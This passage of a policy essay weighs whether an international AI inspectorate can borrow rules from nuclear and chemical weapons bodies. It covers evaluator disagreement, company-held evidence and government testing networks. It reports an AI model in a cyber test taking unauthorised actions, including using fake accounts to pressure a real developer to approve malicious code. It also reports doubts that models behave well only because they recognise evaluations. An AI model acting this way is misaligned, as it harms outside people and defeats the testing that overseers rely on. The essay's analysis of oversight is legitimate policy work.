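Nuclear inspectors mostly check physical material at plants that governments own or strictly license. AI inspectors would check software and calculations inside private companies, and the technology could change between visits. Many scholars therefore doubt that an AI body can learn much from the IAEA or the OPCW.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

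Several criticisms of proposals for an "IAEA for AI" recur in the 43 works that Hatz reviewed. Software is harder to track than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions respond, and private companies lead the field. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules, and no event like Hiroshima has given governments a common view of AI's dangers. Many of the scholars conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake, and several favor combining functions from different institutions, including the IAEA, the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

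Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ. In this view, nuclear history supplies concepts for analysing rivalry, shows which policies fail, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. But Hatz accepts that the cases would have to be much more alike to justify transferring a policy directly. A negotiator who wants to copy the OPCW's 12-hour deadline therefore needs an argument beyond this general comparison.

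Wasil and colleagues looked for institutional lessons in five cases: the IAEA, the OPCW, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and the Biological Weapons Convention. They note that the most capable states often get extra influence, and they recommend strong technical expertise within the governing bodies so that these bodies can follow breakthroughs and respond. A council of governments could meet this recommendation if its members sent engineers as delegates, which would make the council better informed but no less political.

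The best argument for borrowing from the older bodies is that many of their rules deal with how governments behave. An ambassador without instructions cannot vote on either chemical weapons or AI, so a rule that treats silence as consent will have much the same effect in both fields. WAICO has already borrowed its contribution classes from the Universal Postal Union, although AI has little in common with postal services. The OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA, even though chemical inspectors deal with a largely private industry and far more kinds of material than nuclear inspectors do. They changed the rule for starting inspections to suit their own needs.

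This argument works for voting rules, terms of office and dismissal procedures. It works less well for specific deadlines and standards of proof, because these depend on how fast evidence disappears and how good the measurements are. Of the scholars Hatz reviewed, Baker (2023) comes closest to this position. He argues that verifying AI limits might become no harder than the nuclear problems inspectors have already solved, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods and institutional precedents in advance.

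### Evaluators who disagree about the same evidence

Nuclear inspectors weigh material, take samples and compare the results with the operator's books. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. But specialists from rival countries can agree on the size of the error, which leaves the IAEA's Board to argue about what to do.

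AI evaluators have no such agreement, as a 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude models showed. Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its own systems. That August, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thought the evidence could plausibly support either rating.

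Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument as a chain of claims, with probabilities expressed in words. Two of these claims are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that if such misalignment exists, something is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Two readers could accept the whole argument and still estimate the risk very differently. If one takes these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 75 per cent, that reader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by this route is 0.25 per cent (0.01 × 0.25). If the other takes them to mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent, the estimate is 2.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.45), nine times as high.

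METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

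A council needs to know the evaluators' reasons as much as their ratings. If both evaluators report only that the risk is "low", the council will think they agree, even when their reasons call for different policies. If models are safe because they are weak, the risk will rise as they improve and a regulator should prepare to tighten the rules, but if good training makes them safe, better models might be just as safe.

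The review is limited as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from AI automating research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

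By November METR also had doubts about whether a model had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If a treaty set a legal limit at two, a laboratory's compliance could depend on this sort of rounding.

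#### Models that may recognise a test

More testing does not always settle such disputes. In a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

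Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. METR (2026) had raised the same doubt in March about how well Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model could detect misalignment. Repeating the test would not settle the question, because a model that recognises the test could behave well every time. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem when they weigh plutonium, because inspection does not change its weight.

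Measurements of ability have a different weakness. Staff can use them to describe the pace of progress much more reliably than to say which side of a limit a model is on. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 60 hours might therefore have a true horizon anywhere from 26 to 138 hours, so staff could not be sure whether it exceeded a treaty limit of 100 hours.

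When evaluators disagree, someone has to decide how much doubt to tolerate before accusing a state, which is a good reason to leave non-compliance findings to a council. But the disagreement does not justify letting diplomats interpret the tests. The staff should give the council their competing explanations and say what evidence would distinguish them.

An AI body could usefully copy the OPCW's practice of sending samples to at least two outside laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests on samples whose contents the organisers know. The AI body could give the same model to two teams that cannot see each other's results. To test the teams, it could train a hidden flaw into a model and see who finds it. This would show which teams can detect known kinds of flaw, but not whether they would recognise a new one.

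Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to focus on verification. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. On this view, an AI secretariat needs the power to demand evidence more urgently than the power to rule on it.

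### Knowledge inside private companies

The difficulty with Cotra's proposal is that companies own the evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, with the aim that evaluators would understand its systems as well as the company does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

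A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the uses and limits of such access. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible readings. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

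OPCW inspectors also visit private plants and have rules for protecting trade secrets, so private ownership alone does not make AI unique. But governments knew a great deal about chemical weapons because they had made them, whereas companies usually know more about AI than any government does. Companies miss things too. Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months (ai.rud.is).

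Technical staff are better suited to the inspection itself, because an ambassador with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn little, while an experienced evaluator might notice a badly designed test. However, METR got its access because Anthropic agreed, and the White House accord the company signed, which promises outside evaluation, is voluntary. A less willing company could refuse, or withdraw its consent after an unwelcome report. Only a government can make access compulsory, so expert staff would need legal backing from the country where the company operates, which for many of the leading laboratories is the United States.

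### Two dominant states

Two states also dominated nuclear weapons, but the IAEA did not inspect their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons under bilateral treaties, such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and START, and mostly relied on the IAEA to inspect other countries. These bilateral treaties may therefore be better precedents than the IAEA for a treaty meant to bind the United States and China.

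According to Wasil and colleagues, the first START treaty had a joint commission of diplomats, military officers and technical experts, which could act only if both countries agreed. It resolved disputes through diplomacy, which is encouraging for a council with two vetoes. The commission under the later New START treaty did worse. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, and by January 2023 it had not attended a session since October 2021. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired three years later.

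Adding members does not solve the problem if each keeps a veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and other countries have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. An AI body with the same rule might be unable to add a new kind of chip to its list.

The dominance of two states doesn't clearly favour giving authority to either staff or council. Neither government would let international officials overrule it, but a council of the two could stop working because of an unrelated dispute. START I partly addressed this problem by allowing inspectors, in addition to making short-notice visits, to stay at certain missile plants around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Permanent monitors in a data centre would similarly need the two governments' approval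 only once, when relations were calmer, rather than before every inspection. Either government could still expel the monitors, but the other would know at once.

### Limits that lose their meaning

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics. Some critics think the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms is too high, but it does not need revising every year. The compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance, by contrast, has fallen about tenfold every two years. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, 8 kilograms would become 800 grams after two years and 80 grams after four, and inspectors at a large plant could not detect the loss of so little.

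Better algorithms therefore strengthen the case for letting staff adjust a limit, but they also make counting chips and training runs less useful. In a work Hatz reviewed, Sastry and colleagues (2024) warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Copying a model leaves the original intact, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock. Staff who track only chips and training runs could report perfect compliance after a dangerous model had spread.

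### No common view of the danger

In 1945 governments could see what an atomic bomb had done to a city. AI has caused nothing comparable, so ministers who read the same expert brief can reasonably disagree about whether it describes a threat to humanity or a badly run test. If an international body's staff halted training runs to prevent a disaster that half the member states considered imaginary, those states would soon leave. For now, this favours keeping decisions on halts and sanctions with the council, not the staff.

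Agreement about the danger would not be enough. In 1946 both superpowers understood what the bomb could do, but they still could not agree on who should control it. The disagreement over AI may also be partly due to a shortage of evidence. If so, governments could give an international body's staff broad powers to test AI systems and publish the results now, and decide about stronger powers after seeing those results. If ministers still disagreed after several years of shared test results, the cause would more likely be conflicting interests, which further research would not resolve.

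### The network of government institutes

An AI inspectorate would also have to find staff. The IAEA could recruit from national laboratories and state nuclear industries, but most people who understand advanced AI work for the companies and so have conflicts of interest. Few experts check the companies independently. METR's October review had three authors, two of whom, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, were also among the 11 contributors to the November study by Kinniment and colleagues. An international body that hired a dozen such people could severely weaken the organisations that now check the companies.

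Government testing institutes are the most obvious alternative. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

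The network's main joint work has been testing. In 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1. A larger group then compared how safely models responded in ten languages. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, including their cyber abilities and their tendency to leak sensitive information. The testers concentrated on method more than on the models' scores, which was sensible because results can depend heavily on the set-up. These exercises resemble the OPCW's work with its outside laboratories, and could become a way to certify evaluators for an international body.

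The network has no treaty and cannot make decisions for its members. It cannot enter a laboratory, set a binding limit or declare a breach. Its experts work for their own governments, so an inspectorate would have to employ its experts directly to avoid repeating UNSCOM's mistake of relying on staff lent by governments.

China does not belong to the network, and in 2025 a group of Chinese institutions formed a separate one, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Beijing would see a secretariat recruited mainly from the ten members much as Moscow saw the IAEA's American-trained staff. Joint tests between the two groups would be a low-risk way to begin correcting this. They could use a model whose weights are already public, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. The tests would show whether Chinese and Western evaluators interpret the same results the same way.
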